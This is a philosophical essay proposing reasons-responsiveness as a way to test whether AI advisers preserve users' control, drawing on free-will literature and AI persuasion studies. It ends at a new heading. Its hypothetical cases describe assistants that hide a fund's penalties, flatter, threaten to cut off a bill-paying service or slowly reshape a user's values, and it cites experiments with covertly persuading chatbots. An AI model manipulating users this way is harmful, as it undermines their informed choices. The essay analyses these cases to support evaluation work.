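# Reasons-responsiveness as a test of whether AI preserves human agency

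## What would a test of a person's control over a choice have to show?

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against a choice and to choose in light of them. The idea comes from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, among others, used it to explain what control a person must have over an action to be fairly held responsible for it. It may also help assess the influence of AI systems, which people now ask for advice about money, health and relationships. That influence can help a person decide or reduce her control over the decision. If control over a choice depends on responsiveness to reasons, then measuring whether she has lost responsiveness could distinguish these effects. Such a test would concern the person's responsiveness to reasons, not the AI's.

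There is no accepted way yet to measure a person's control over a choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with advice from more than 100 experts, found no consensus definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and found that autonomy is difficult to assess in practice.

### A saver and five assistants

Maya, a hypothetical saver, has $20,000 in a savings account and hopes to buy a flat next year. She asks an AI assistant whether to move the money into an investment fund. Over the past ten years the fund has grown faster than her account. But it charges 2% a year (about $400 for her), could lose a third of its value in a bad year, and penalises anyone who withdraws within three years.

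Her question is ordinary. In a Gallup survey, about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, and only 3% of US adults trusted it "a great deal" on managing money (Morga, 2026, *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, Associated Press). Suppose Maya's conversation goes in one of five ways.

1. *Balanced evidence.* The assistant sets out the returns, the fee, the possible loss and the penalty, asks when she will need the money, and leaves her to decide.
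2. *One-sided truth.* Everything the assistant tells her is true, but it mentions only what favours the fund. She never hears of the penalty.
3. *Pressure.* The assistant tells Maya that she has a rare head for money and that clever people are signing up tonight.
4. *Threat.* The assistant also runs the service through which Maya pays her rent and bills, and it will withdraw that service unless she moves her savings.
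5. *Slow change.* Over months of friendly conversation the assistant brings Maya to care less about a home and more about getting rich. When she finally asks about the fund, it gives her balanced evidence, and the fund now suits what she wants.

Maya may move the money in all five versions, and in all five she presses the button herself.

### Agency, autonomy, control and reasons

Agency, in the most basic sense, is the power to act. Maya exercises it when she transfers the money, but she would have done nothing if a bank error had moved the same sum. She acts in every version of the case, so agency in this sense cannot distinguish one version from another. Personal autonomy is more demanding because it means governing one's own choices and life, and a person can have more or less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that everyone acts under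 influences they never authorised, so a theory of autonomy has to explain why some of these influences undermine self-government while others only contribute to it.

Philosophers disagree about the answer. Some hold that a person governs herself when her motives fit her own values or higher-order desires, wherever those came from. Maya would then pass in the slow-change version, because the assistant changed her values along with her motive and the two still fit. On reasons-responsive views, she governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Bengio and colleagues instead divide autonomy into authenticity, which means having values and motives of one's own, and agency in a fuller sense, which means having the opportunity and freedom to enact one's choices. Competence, the ability to understand and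 plan, supports both. On this account, the threat undermines Maya's agency, the slow change undermines her authenticity, and the missing facts leave her less competent to judge this particular fund.

Control concerns a single choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) distinguishes two accounts of it. On the first, Maya has control if she can select among alternatives, such as moving the money or leaving it. On the second, she has control if she is the source of what she does. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. It seems to threaten control on both accounts, because Maya's decision would follow from events before her birth. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free or responsible even if determinism is true.

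One compatibilist strategy is to ask what a person would have done if she had had different reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* gives the example of Allison, who decides to walk her dog. On this view, her decision is free if news of a blizzard would have led her to decide otherwise. If someone had brainwashed her into walking the dog at a set hour, the news would make no difference. Similarly, we can ask whether Maya would have stayed out of the fund if its fee had been 6%. That question has an answer whether or not determinism is true, which is a large part of the idea's appeal for measurement.

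"Reason" has two senses here. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows it. A motivating reason is the consideration she acts on. The early-withdrawal penalty is a normative reason for Maya to keep her savings where they are, even if nobody tells her about it. If she moves the money because the assistant admired her judgement, the admiration is her motivating reason, but a poor normative one. The two can also differ when a person does the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks, which would reduce child obesity, because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. So a good investment doesn't prove that Maya responded to the reasons for it. A threat also creates a normative reason, because the prospect of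 losing the means to pay her rent counts in favour of giving in.

### What an operational test is

An operational test is a procedure with an observable result that stands in for a concept. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman went further, writing that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had practical reasons to worry about measurement, because his laboratory reached pressures at which every known gauge failed and he had to devise new ones.

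Taken literally, operationalism has the odd result that "length" names two concepts, because a ruler gives the length of a table and the travel time of light gives the distance to the moon. Most philosophers and psychologists now regard the doctrine as extreme. A test of control needs only the weaker idea that a procedure can stand in for a concept and sometimes get it wrong. Bridgman's working rule that a new operation must agree with the old one wherever both apply is still useful. No established procedure measures control over a choice, but people have firm judgements about brainwashing at one extreme and a well-informed decision at the other. A new procedure has to match those judgements before anyone should trust it on the cases in between.

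### Why changed minds and satisfied users are not enough

The simplest test, counting how many people change their minds, cannot distinguish good advice from bad, because both change minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, a measure of changed minds would have given almost the same result whichever side the model argued. Belief on a 100-point scale rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size was not statistically significant.

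Users' approval is no better a test, and in that experiment it would have given the wrong answer. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor.

The experiment closest to Maya's case is in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025). Participants played investors with given preferences, discussed four shares with an AI adviser, and ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's. Rankings made after talking to a cheerful, extroverted adviser correlated with the expert's at only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.26 after talking to a cautious, conscientious one. The cheerful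 adviser emphasised a share's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. Participants still said they were more willing to use it, by 5.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. The comparison involved only 31 people, with none of their own money at stake, and used a small model, so the gap in the rankings is only suggestive.

Everyday use shows a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not match her values. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than the baseline. They add that a change in behaviour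 is not disempowering in itself. Their definition concerns outcomes, which makes it slightly different from a test of control. If the fund published a wrong figure and an honest assistant repeated it, Maya would hold a false belief and count as partly disempowered, even though nobody had steered her.

The one-sided version of Maya's conversation would pass a test of whether the assistant's statements are true, although this test looks more promising. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims in favour of the conspiracy theories that were explicitly false fell to 5.9%. Belief in the theories still rose by about 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. Truthfulness therefore helps a good deal, but a mostly accurate case can still lead people towards a false conclusion.

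These measures leave out the connection between a person's response and the merits of the advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 US adults, found that the style of AI financial advice and the way its source was labelled affected how people judged it, and that those judgements were closely associated with trust. It concludes that designers should help users assess the reasoning and the risks, so that they trust a recommendation as much as it warrants. An expert label can itself be a good reason to listen if it is true.

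### Four requirements

A usable test has to sort the five versions plausibly. The balanced version must pass, because a test that rejects it would treat all influence as harm and deprive people of help they want. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) argues that generative AI could provide affordable guidance and avoid some of the costs and conflicts of interest of human advisers. It also finds that the advice depends on what users ask, so Maya might miss the penalty because she asked only about returns. The threat and the slow change should not pass as free choices. One-sided truth and pressure fall in between, depending on how much the assistant leaves out and how hard it pushes. The verdict should not depend on whether Maya moved the money in any of the versions.

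A test must measure degrees of control because some cases fall between full control and none. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book to keep.

| How readers met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
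| Chat assistant that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |

A yes-or-no verdict would leave out most of this information. The percentages measure steering, which doesn't by itself show loss of control, since a persuader with excellent reasons would also score highly. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and their quality cannot explain why people chose them more often.

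The test should also not depend on knowing the influencer's goal. Many definitions of manipulation refer to that goal, but it is hard to establish for an AI system, because people dispute whether such systems have intentions at all and companies seldom publish the instructions they give them. Salvi and colleagues knew their assistants' goals because they had written the instructions, but Maya sees only the words on her screen. A tester can instead vary the facts, or the instructions if they are accessible, and observe what people choose.

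Finally, the test must be hard to game, because developers will train their systems to pass any test that matters commercially. A system could easily pass a test that asked users whether they had noticed any steering. In the same experiment, readers' accuracy at picking out the promoted books was 17.9% when the assistant persuaded openly and 9.5% when it was given a single instruction to conceal the effort, yet the concealing assistant still sold far more sponsored books than the search engine did. A system could also pass a test for disclosure and still steer users, since the warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. Asking people later whether they stood by their choice would not help much either. When readers could swap their book for a dollar, learning of the persuasion lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Those readers had little cause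 for regret, since they had lost at most a better e-book, and Maya might react differently to losing the deposit on her flat.

### Blame and protection

Philosophers developed theories of reasons-responsiveness largely to settle when praise and blame are fair. A theory that does this well may do badly at protecting people. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills Desdemona after Iago deceives him about her fidelity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Othello as the author of his act, and as accountable for it even if jealousy had left him unable to follow the evidence. That is a reasonable view of blame, but anyone who wanted to protect Othello would start by trying to stop Iago from deceiving him.

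Maya's case has the same structure. Suppose flattery sways her and she loses a deposit she had promised to share with her sister. Her sister can fairly blame her, since a sensible adult could have asked about penalties, but the assistant may still have reduced Maya's control over the choice.

The relevant reasons also differ. Blame usually requires some grasp of right and wrong, which a person can lack while still governing herself, whereas the facts that should guide Maya concern fees and dates. We also blame one person for one act after it happens, while a regulator or developer has to judge a product across many users before it harms anyone. An assistant that leads one saver in twenty to choose the wrong fund may be unfit for release even if every one of those savers remains competent enough to answer for her decision. Even if both tasks can use the same scale of responsiveness, they will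 probably need different thresholds.

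## What does it mean to respond to reasons?

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of case that persuaded many compatibilists to reject the seemingly obvious view that a person controls what she does only if she could have done something else. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead and would prefer Jones to do it unprompted, but he has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones shows none and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never has to act.

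Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as much to blame as any other murderer. If he is, then the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, which holds that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, is false. People also seem responsible for good deeds they could not have avoided. *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) discusses two cases from Fischer and Ravizza in which a villain has put a device in someone's brain. Sam shoots a mayor and Mary saves a drowning child, each for their own reasons. The device would have forced the same act if either had decided differently, but it was never triggered, so Sam is responsible for the killing and Mary for the rescue.

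Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's conclusion. Some object that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replies that a blush or a furrowed brow is too slight to give control to someone who would otherwise have none, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. Other compatibilists hold that Jones was able to refrain all along, because Black's presence doesn't change how Jones is disposed to choose. This disagreement has limited bearing on a test, because both camps set Black aside and ask how the process that actually moved Jones would have responded to different reasons.

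A tester who forgot to set Black aside would get the wrong answer. Suppose Maya's assistant gives her balanced evidence about the fund, but is instructed to start flattering and hurrying her if she leans against buying. She leans towards buying, so the flattery never starts. If the tester reruns the conversation with a fee of 6% instead of 2%, Maya leans against the fund, the flattery begins, and she buys after all. It then looks as if fees make no difference to her, even though she weighed the fee sensibly in the original conversation. The tester must therefore remove the unused instruction when judging her choice, but it would be better to leave it in when judging the assistant, because other savers will lean against buying and trigger it.

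### Control without alternatives

Fischer calls access to real alternatives regulative control. Jones lacks it, but he still has what Fischer calls guidance control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a compulsion, or a device that stimulates the brain. Whether the mechanism is "her own" is a separate condition, which concerns how she came to act on it.

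Assessing the mechanism behind Jones's action, rather than Jones himself, avoids the problem that Black creates. If Jones had noticed a police car outside, he still would not have held back, because Black would have stepped in. But Jones's deliberation, without interference, might well have led him to hold back. Such hypothetical cases describe a disposition of the process he actually used, much as "it would dissolve in water" describes a sugar lump that stays dry. Fischer insists that they don't show that Jones had other options.

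### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

The next question is how responsive the mechanism has to be. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the third chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza reject two simple answers and settle on one in between. Each answer depends on how the same mechanism would respond to different reasons. A "sufficient reason to do otherwise" is one good enough to justify acting differently.

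- *Strong responsiveness:* whenever there was a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- *Weak responsiveness:* there is at least one possible case in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
- *Moderate responsiveness:* she would recognise sufficient reasons in an understandable pattern, and would act on at least one.

Under the strong standard, nobody would be responsible for knowingly doing wrong, because anyone who does so has ignored a sufficient reason against it. This makes the standard too strict. The weak standard is too lenient, because a person with a very strange sensitivity to reasons can meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is greatly enjoying a waltz but needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would not stop for $1,001, or for any sum except exactly $1,000, something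 has gone wrong with her reasoning, even though there is a reason that would stop her. The table extends the example to all three standards.

| Reason to stop waltzing | Strongly responsive Matilda | Moderately responsive Matilda | Only weakly responsive Matilda |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offer of $1,000 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| An offer of $5,000 | Stops | Stops | Sees no reason to stop, and waltzes on |
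| Her mother has had a serious accident | Stops | Knows she should stop, and waltzes on | Sees no reason to stop, and waltzes on |

The philosopher McKenna, who has challenged Fischer and Ravizza on several points, takes up their observation that requiring responsiveness to more reasons would not help. A woman whose decision about helping a man would change only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic responds to three reasons, but her pattern is as perverse as if she responded to only one. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives Fischer and Ravizza's name for this difficulty, the "problem of strange patterns". Whiteley had already argued in 1992 that weak responsiveness could work only with limits on which reasons count.

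### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza call the recognition of reasons receptivity and the capacity to act on them reactivity. Their moderate standard is much stricter about receptivity than about reactivity.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain receptivity with the example of Eric, who is thinking of buying Super Bowl tickets and sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to. If he would not also see $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy, he hasn't understood why $1,000 was one. So receptivity requires a pattern that makes sense to a third party who understands the person's values and beliefs. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer who asks the person about one case after another and checks that her answers are in touch with reality. They also require her to recognise some moral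 reasons, which matters for blame but hardly for Maya's fund.

Maya would be easy to interview this way. If she counts a $400 fee against the fund but dismisses a $2,000 penalty, she probably hasn't understood how the penalty would affect her. But if she says she wouldn't mind the penalty because she has decided to rent for five more years, her answer makes sense. The interviewer has to know her plans to tell whether her pattern of answers is strange or reasonable.

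Reactivity is harder to establish, because people can see a reason clearly and still fail to act on it. Coates and Swenson quote the writer Andrew Solomon on a bout of depression in which he could not get out of bed to shower. He wept because his inability seemed to him "so idiotic". This suggests that he still recognised the reasons for getting up, so an interviewer who asked him about those reasons would have found nothing wrong with him.

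For reactivity, Fischer and Ravizza require only that the person would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. They defend this weak requirement by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they argue, it can react to any of them, including the one the person actually ignored. The moderately responsive Matilda would stop for $1,000, so her deliberation could also have stopped her for her mother's sake, and we can blame her for continuing to waltz.

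### The man who would leave home only for a fire

Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, tested this claim with the case of Fred, a man whose agoraphobia is so strong that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has said or offered. He even misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred fears fire more than going out, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. We can suppose he recognises reasons as well as anyone. He would also act on one of them, so he is responsible for staying at home according to Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Mele thinks this is the wrong result, since Fred did not bring the phobia on himself and only something as frightening as a fire would get him to leave.

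Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. To be responsible, in their sense, is to be a candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which leaves open whether anyone ought to resent him. They want to distinguish Fred from a man with a truly irresistible urge, or one whose brain is being stimulated with electrodes, because those men have no control at all. They also suggest that a theory of blame could take into account how drastic an incentive Fred needs. By 2006 Fischer was willing to accept a stricter condition on reactivity, using what he called "spheres of responsiveness", so that a reaction found only in the outer spheres would not be enough for responsibility. He did not try to say where the spheres' borders lie.

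The 2000 reply is reasonable in a theory of responsibility, where a second judgement about blame can still excuse Fred. A test of whether an assistant has reduced Maya's control includes no second judgement. Suppose the assistant's pressure left her so set on the fund that only news of the manager's arrest would have stopped her. She would still count as in control under a test that required only one reaction in one possible case. Mele's objection therefore succeeds when the aim is to protect people, and the test must require more reactivity.

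McKenna's main objection to weak reactivity would apply even to people without a phobia. We blame a wrongdoer for ignoring a reason that she recognised. If determinism is true, she would ignore that reason every time, given the same past. The theory must therefore base her control on her reactions to other reasons, never on her reaction to the one we blame her for ignoring. Fischer and Ravizza can answer only by claiming that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. They rely on this claim in Fred's case, where they say that his mechanism could have responded even to the wedding.

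That claim is doubtful as psychology. Someone who has reacted to nothing for ten years, but would react to a fire, seems to have the capacity to react to fires, though not necessarily to other reasons. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also disputes the claim, arguing from the psychology of psychopaths that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two subsystems. If so, we might learn little from a person's reaction to money about how she would react to someone else's pain. Fischer later says, more cautiously, that a person who can react to any reason may have great difficulty doing so in a particular context. That is easier to believe, but it gives the tester no shortcut, because the tester wants to know how difficult it was for her to react.

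McKenna's own remedy is to require more than one case of reacting, but less than the regular pattern that receptivity requires. He admits, crediting Mele, that it is hard to say how much less. He also suggests keeping the reason the person ignored and changing her other beliefs around it. This test, which resembles one suggested by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, would be useful in practice. Maya bought the fund despite knowing about the penalty, so we can ask whether the same penalty would have stopped her if she had believed that her landlord was about to sell. If it would have, she has at least some reactivity to the penalty itself, and nobody has to infer it from her reaction to something else.

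### Which process is the same process?

Each of these tests requires holding the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, but Fischer and Ravizza never give a general rule for deciding when a mechanism is still the same one. Their discussion of Brown, who is addicted to an invented drug called Plezu, shows the problem. Suppose Brown would refuse the drug only if a very strong reason gave him extra energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that a different mechanism would then be at work, so his refusal would not show that the mechanism he actually acts on can react to reasons. McKenna objects that nothing supports this reading over a simpler one, on which a single mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. Their reading also seems to conflict with their reply about Fred. A fire would surely give Fred extra energy and focus, yet they treat him as acting on the same mechanism whether or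 not the house is burning.

Haji offers a more definite rule. He identifies the mechanism by the desire that leads to the action, and counts the desire as the same only if the motives behind it and the person's scheme of values stay the same. On this rule, a severe addict's craving is one mechanism throughout, and it would respond to very little except, say, the fear of immediate death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fischer and Ravizza could adopt the rule as a friendly amendment. The rule would be hard to apply to Maya, though, because a tester can't observe her motives directly and a conversation may change them from minute to minute.

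How we describe the mechanism behind someone's action can decide whether it counts as reasons-responsive. Coates and Swenson discuss Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport after promising to. They take the mechanism to be her "depressed practical reasoning", and ask what would have got her to leave the flat while reasoning that way. They think a million dollars would have, and so would smoke in the flat. If they had taken the mechanism to be practical reasoning in general, they would have had to include how Marcia reasons on her good days, when a promise is enough. Similarly, Maya may respond well to fees when she thinks alone and hardly at all while the assistant is flattering her. She would then pass the test if the mechanism is "Maya deliberating" but fail if it is "Maya deliberating under flattery".

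A test of the assistant's influence should use the narrower description of the mechanism, because the tester wants to know about the effect of the flattery. But the description can also be too narrow. If it includes every thought Maya had, then changing the fee also changes the mechanism, and no test is possible. The sensible course is to hold fixed what a tester can control, such as the assistant's instructions, its manner and the length of the conversation, and to let Maya's thoughts respond to the facts. An experimenter can do this without solving the philosophical problem.

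### Persons and actual causes

Carl Ginet proposed testing the person instead of the mechanism. In a Frankfurt case, we would consider Jones as he actually was, with the dispositions he had while Black stood idle, and ask whether he would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer finds this attractive but suspects that the old difficulty will return, because we would need to say what makes someone still "the agent as he actually was" when the situation changes. That may be no easier than saying what makes a mechanism the same. McKenna has since defended his own theory that tests persons.

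The two approaches give different information about Maya. A test of the person would show whether she is generally good at weighing fees and penalties, which might matter to a bank deciding what to sell her. But it could hide what the assistant did, because she could be a careful saver in general and still have reasoned badly on the evening she moved her $20,000. A test of that one choice has to examine the process behind it.

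Carolina Sartorio, in *Causation and Free Will* (2016), departs further from Fischer and Ravizza. She argues that our freedom depends only on the actual causes of what we do, not on what we would have done in other circumstances. She explains responsiveness through those actual causes, which for a free action include the absence of reasons against it. For example, two people take a drug, and only one is an addict. The non-addict takes it partly because nothing urgent calls for her attention, so the absence of an emergency is among the causes of her action. The addict would have taken it anyway, and that absence plays little or no part in causing his action.

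Sartorio's theory answers a worry about any hypothetical test, which is that what Maya would have done in circumstances that never arose seems irrelevant to whether she controlled what she did on Tuesday. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* defends the hypothetical approach using David Lewis's account of causal explanation. It argues that facts about what she would have done are relevant because they carry information about the causal history of what she did. Sartorio (2018) leaves open whether causal facts themselves depend on hypothetical ones, and claims only that the causal facts bear directly on freedom.

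Someone measuring reasons-responsiveness can work with either theory. Nobody can observe an absent emergency causing a choice, and to find out whether the low fee was part of why Maya bought, someone has to raise the fee and see whether she, or savers like her, stop buying. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the result partly describes what her control consists in, while on Sartorio's it is evidence about causes. That evidence can mislead when, as in the Frankfurt case, there is an unused backup. If a second salesman had been ready to persuade Maya at any higher fee, she would have bought anyway, even though the low fee was a real cause of her choice.

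### Would another compatibilist theory make a better test?

Frankfurt's own theory needs no hypothetical cases, which would make it much easier to apply. He distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. On his view, a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. In his example, an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wishes her craving did not move her, does not act freely. A willing addict, who is glad of her craving, does act freely, although she could not have resisted it. Gary Watson objected that a person can be just as divided about her second-order desires, and proposed instead that she acts freely when her motives agree with her judgement of what is valuable. J. David Velleman then asked why her value judgements should represent her any more than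 her desires do.

On either account, a tester could ask Maya whether she wants to be the sort of person who acts on this wish to invest, or whether she judges investing worthwhile. If she said, "I can't believe I let it talk me into that," that would be some evidence that she had lost control. A yes would be weaker evidence that she had kept it, because an influence can produce the endorsement along with the choice, as it does in the slow-change version of her case. Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He holds that a manipulator can give someone a whole new character and that the person is then responsible for acting from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. This view of responsibility is consistent, but it makes endorsement a poor way to detect influence.

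Endorsement and responsiveness can each occur without the other. The willing addict endorses a craving that no reason could overcome, so she is free by Frankfurt's standard but lacks guidance control by Fischer and Ravizza's. Maya, by contrast, might weigh fees and penalties well while wishing she cared less about money.

Susan Wolf's Reason View, set out in *Freedom within Reason* (1990), is more demanding. Wolf starts from clear cases such as hypnosis, kleptomania and action under duress, as Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain in a review of the book. She concludes that a responsible person must be able to act in accordance with what is true and good. Inner harmony is not enough, so a brainwashed person who endorses everything he does would fail her condition if the brainwashing had left him unable to see or act on the good. Wolf's theory is also unusual in treating praise and blame differently.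 Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons deserves praise even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right. Fischer and Ravizza reject this asymmetry because Sam and Mary both seem responsible, even though the device removes the alternative in both cases.

Wolf's theory would be hard to turn into a test, because someone must first say what is good. This is easy for some of Maya's reasons, since a higher fee for the same fund is clearly worse for her. It is harder to say whether she ought to want a home more than a chance of wealth, and a developer or regulator who answered that for her would be taking over part of the decision that the test is meant to protect. The asymmetry in Wolf's theory would also make the verdict on Maya's control depend partly on whether she had chosen well, so two savers under identical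 pressure could get different verdicts because one happened to end up with the better product.

Fischer and Ravizza avoid most of this by measuring a person's pattern of recognition against her own values and beliefs, and by using the reasonable interviewer to check that the pattern is sane. Their standard still has some of Frankfurt's difficulty, because if an assistant has changed Maya's values, the interviewer will find her new pattern understandable.

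### What a measurer has to fix

Philosophers can leave the theory general, but a tester must specify which reasons are relevant and what to vary. The relevant reasons depend on what each saver wants. The three-year penalty is very important to Maya because she plans to buy a flat next year, but it might hardly matter to a colleague with no such plan. The tester must also decide whether to vary the facts or what the assistant tells Maya about them. In the one-sided version of the conversation, Maya never hears of the penalty. She would stop if someone told her, so her capacity to respond is intact and she meets the moderate standard. But if the fund doubled the penalty and the assistant stayed silent, she would still buy into the fund. Her choice does not respond to the penalty, although she is capable of responding to it. A tester who changes only what Maya hears will miss this effect of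 the assistant's silence.

The range of situations matters just as much. Almost anyone will react to a burning house or a million dollars, and almost nobody will react to a fee that rises from 2% to 2.01%, so we learn little about control from either kind of case. The useful cases are fees, losses and penalties that a saver might really face and that are large enough to change the mind of a sensible person in her position. A tester could organise these cases using Fischer's spheres of responsiveness, with the most realistic at the centre, but would have to decide where each sphere ends because Fischer does not.

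The tester needs to describe the process in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the assistant's instructions, the length of the conversation and any unused backup that the tester has switched off. Even then, a person can make a given choice for the first time only once. If Maya has already decided about the fund at 2%, that conversation will affect her answer at 6%. Testers will therefore often have to compare groups of similar savers, which shows how an assistant affects people like Maya but leaves some doubt about Maya herself.

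The hardest thing to settle is how responsive a person must be. The standard should require more than one reaction, but not a reaction to every sufficient reason. Some philosophers have made responsibility a matter of degree, and another proposal is to observe how a mechanism behaves over time instead of across possible cases. Either way, a test of an AI system needs a comparison with how the person would have chosen without it, which Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not supply. Their standard is a threshold that a person meets or fails on her own. But many savers ignore fees without any help. If Maya would have ignored this fee after reading the fund's brochure alone, her choice shows little responsiveness to it, but the assistant did not make her less responsive.

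## Can someone respond to reasons and still be under another's control?

Moderate reasons-responsiveness describes how a person reasons when she chooses, but not how she came to reason that way. Opponents of compatibilism use this gap to describe people who weigh reasons well and endorse their own motives, but only because someone else arranged for them to be that way. If such people are not responsible for what they do, responding to reasons is not enough for responsibility. It may not be enough for control over a choice either, which would be a problem for any test based on reasons-responsiveness.

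De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of the argument:

1. A person whom someone has manipulated into an act is neither free nor responsible in performing it.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility separates her from an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true.
3. Therefore ordinary people in such a world are neither free nor responsible, and compatibilism is false.

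The argument needs an example in which the manipulation looks bad enough to excuse the person, or nobody will accept the first premise. The manipulation also has to leave her reasoning as healthy as anyone's, or the second premise fails.

### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom tries to meet both demands with a series of four cases. In each, determinism is true and Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons.

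| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly | Compatibilist conditions the case is built to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that alters his brain just before he starts to deliberate | Desires in harmony, no irresistible urge, an act in character, moderate reasons-responsiveness |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him long in advance, and he then lives a seemingly normal life | The same, and his plans and commitments can also develop continuously up to the killing |
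| 3 | He grows up in a selfish society that trains him to think this way | The same, and nobody has tampered with his brain |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | The same, and there is no manipulator |

*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) quotes Pereboom's account of Plum's psychology in the first case. Plum could resist his desire to kill White, and that desire fits his second-order desires, as Frankfurt's theory requires. He acts in character, though only because the neuroscientists have often made him selfish before. He recognises a suitable pattern of reasons, would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different, and usually follows moral reasons when the selfish ones are weak. He therefore meets Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard of reasons-responsiveness.

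Pereboom's argument moves through the cases in order:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility.
3. Therefore Plum is not responsible in Case 4, where he is simply a person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom then argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility in the manipulation cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. This is equally true in Case 4.

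Critics have attacked the first step as well as the ones between cases. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that the neuroscientists' intervention changes the kind of process going on, so that Plum does not act intentionally at all in Case 1. If so, we cannot infer anything from his innocence there about people who do act intentionally. Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) says that an objection Demetriou published in 2010 led Pereboom to weaken the argument considerably, though Matheson thinks he did not need to. Others accept that Plum acts in Case 1 but think he is less blameworthy than usual. Montminy and Tinney, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss, point out that Plum would refrain from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations where he could gain by it, so doing the right thing is harder for him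 than for most people.

This last reply is useful to a tester. Plum passes the moderate standard because it requires so little reactivity, but he would score low on a test of how often he reacts to reasons in realistic situations. Someone whose manipulator had been more careful would still score well.

### Ernie, designed before birth

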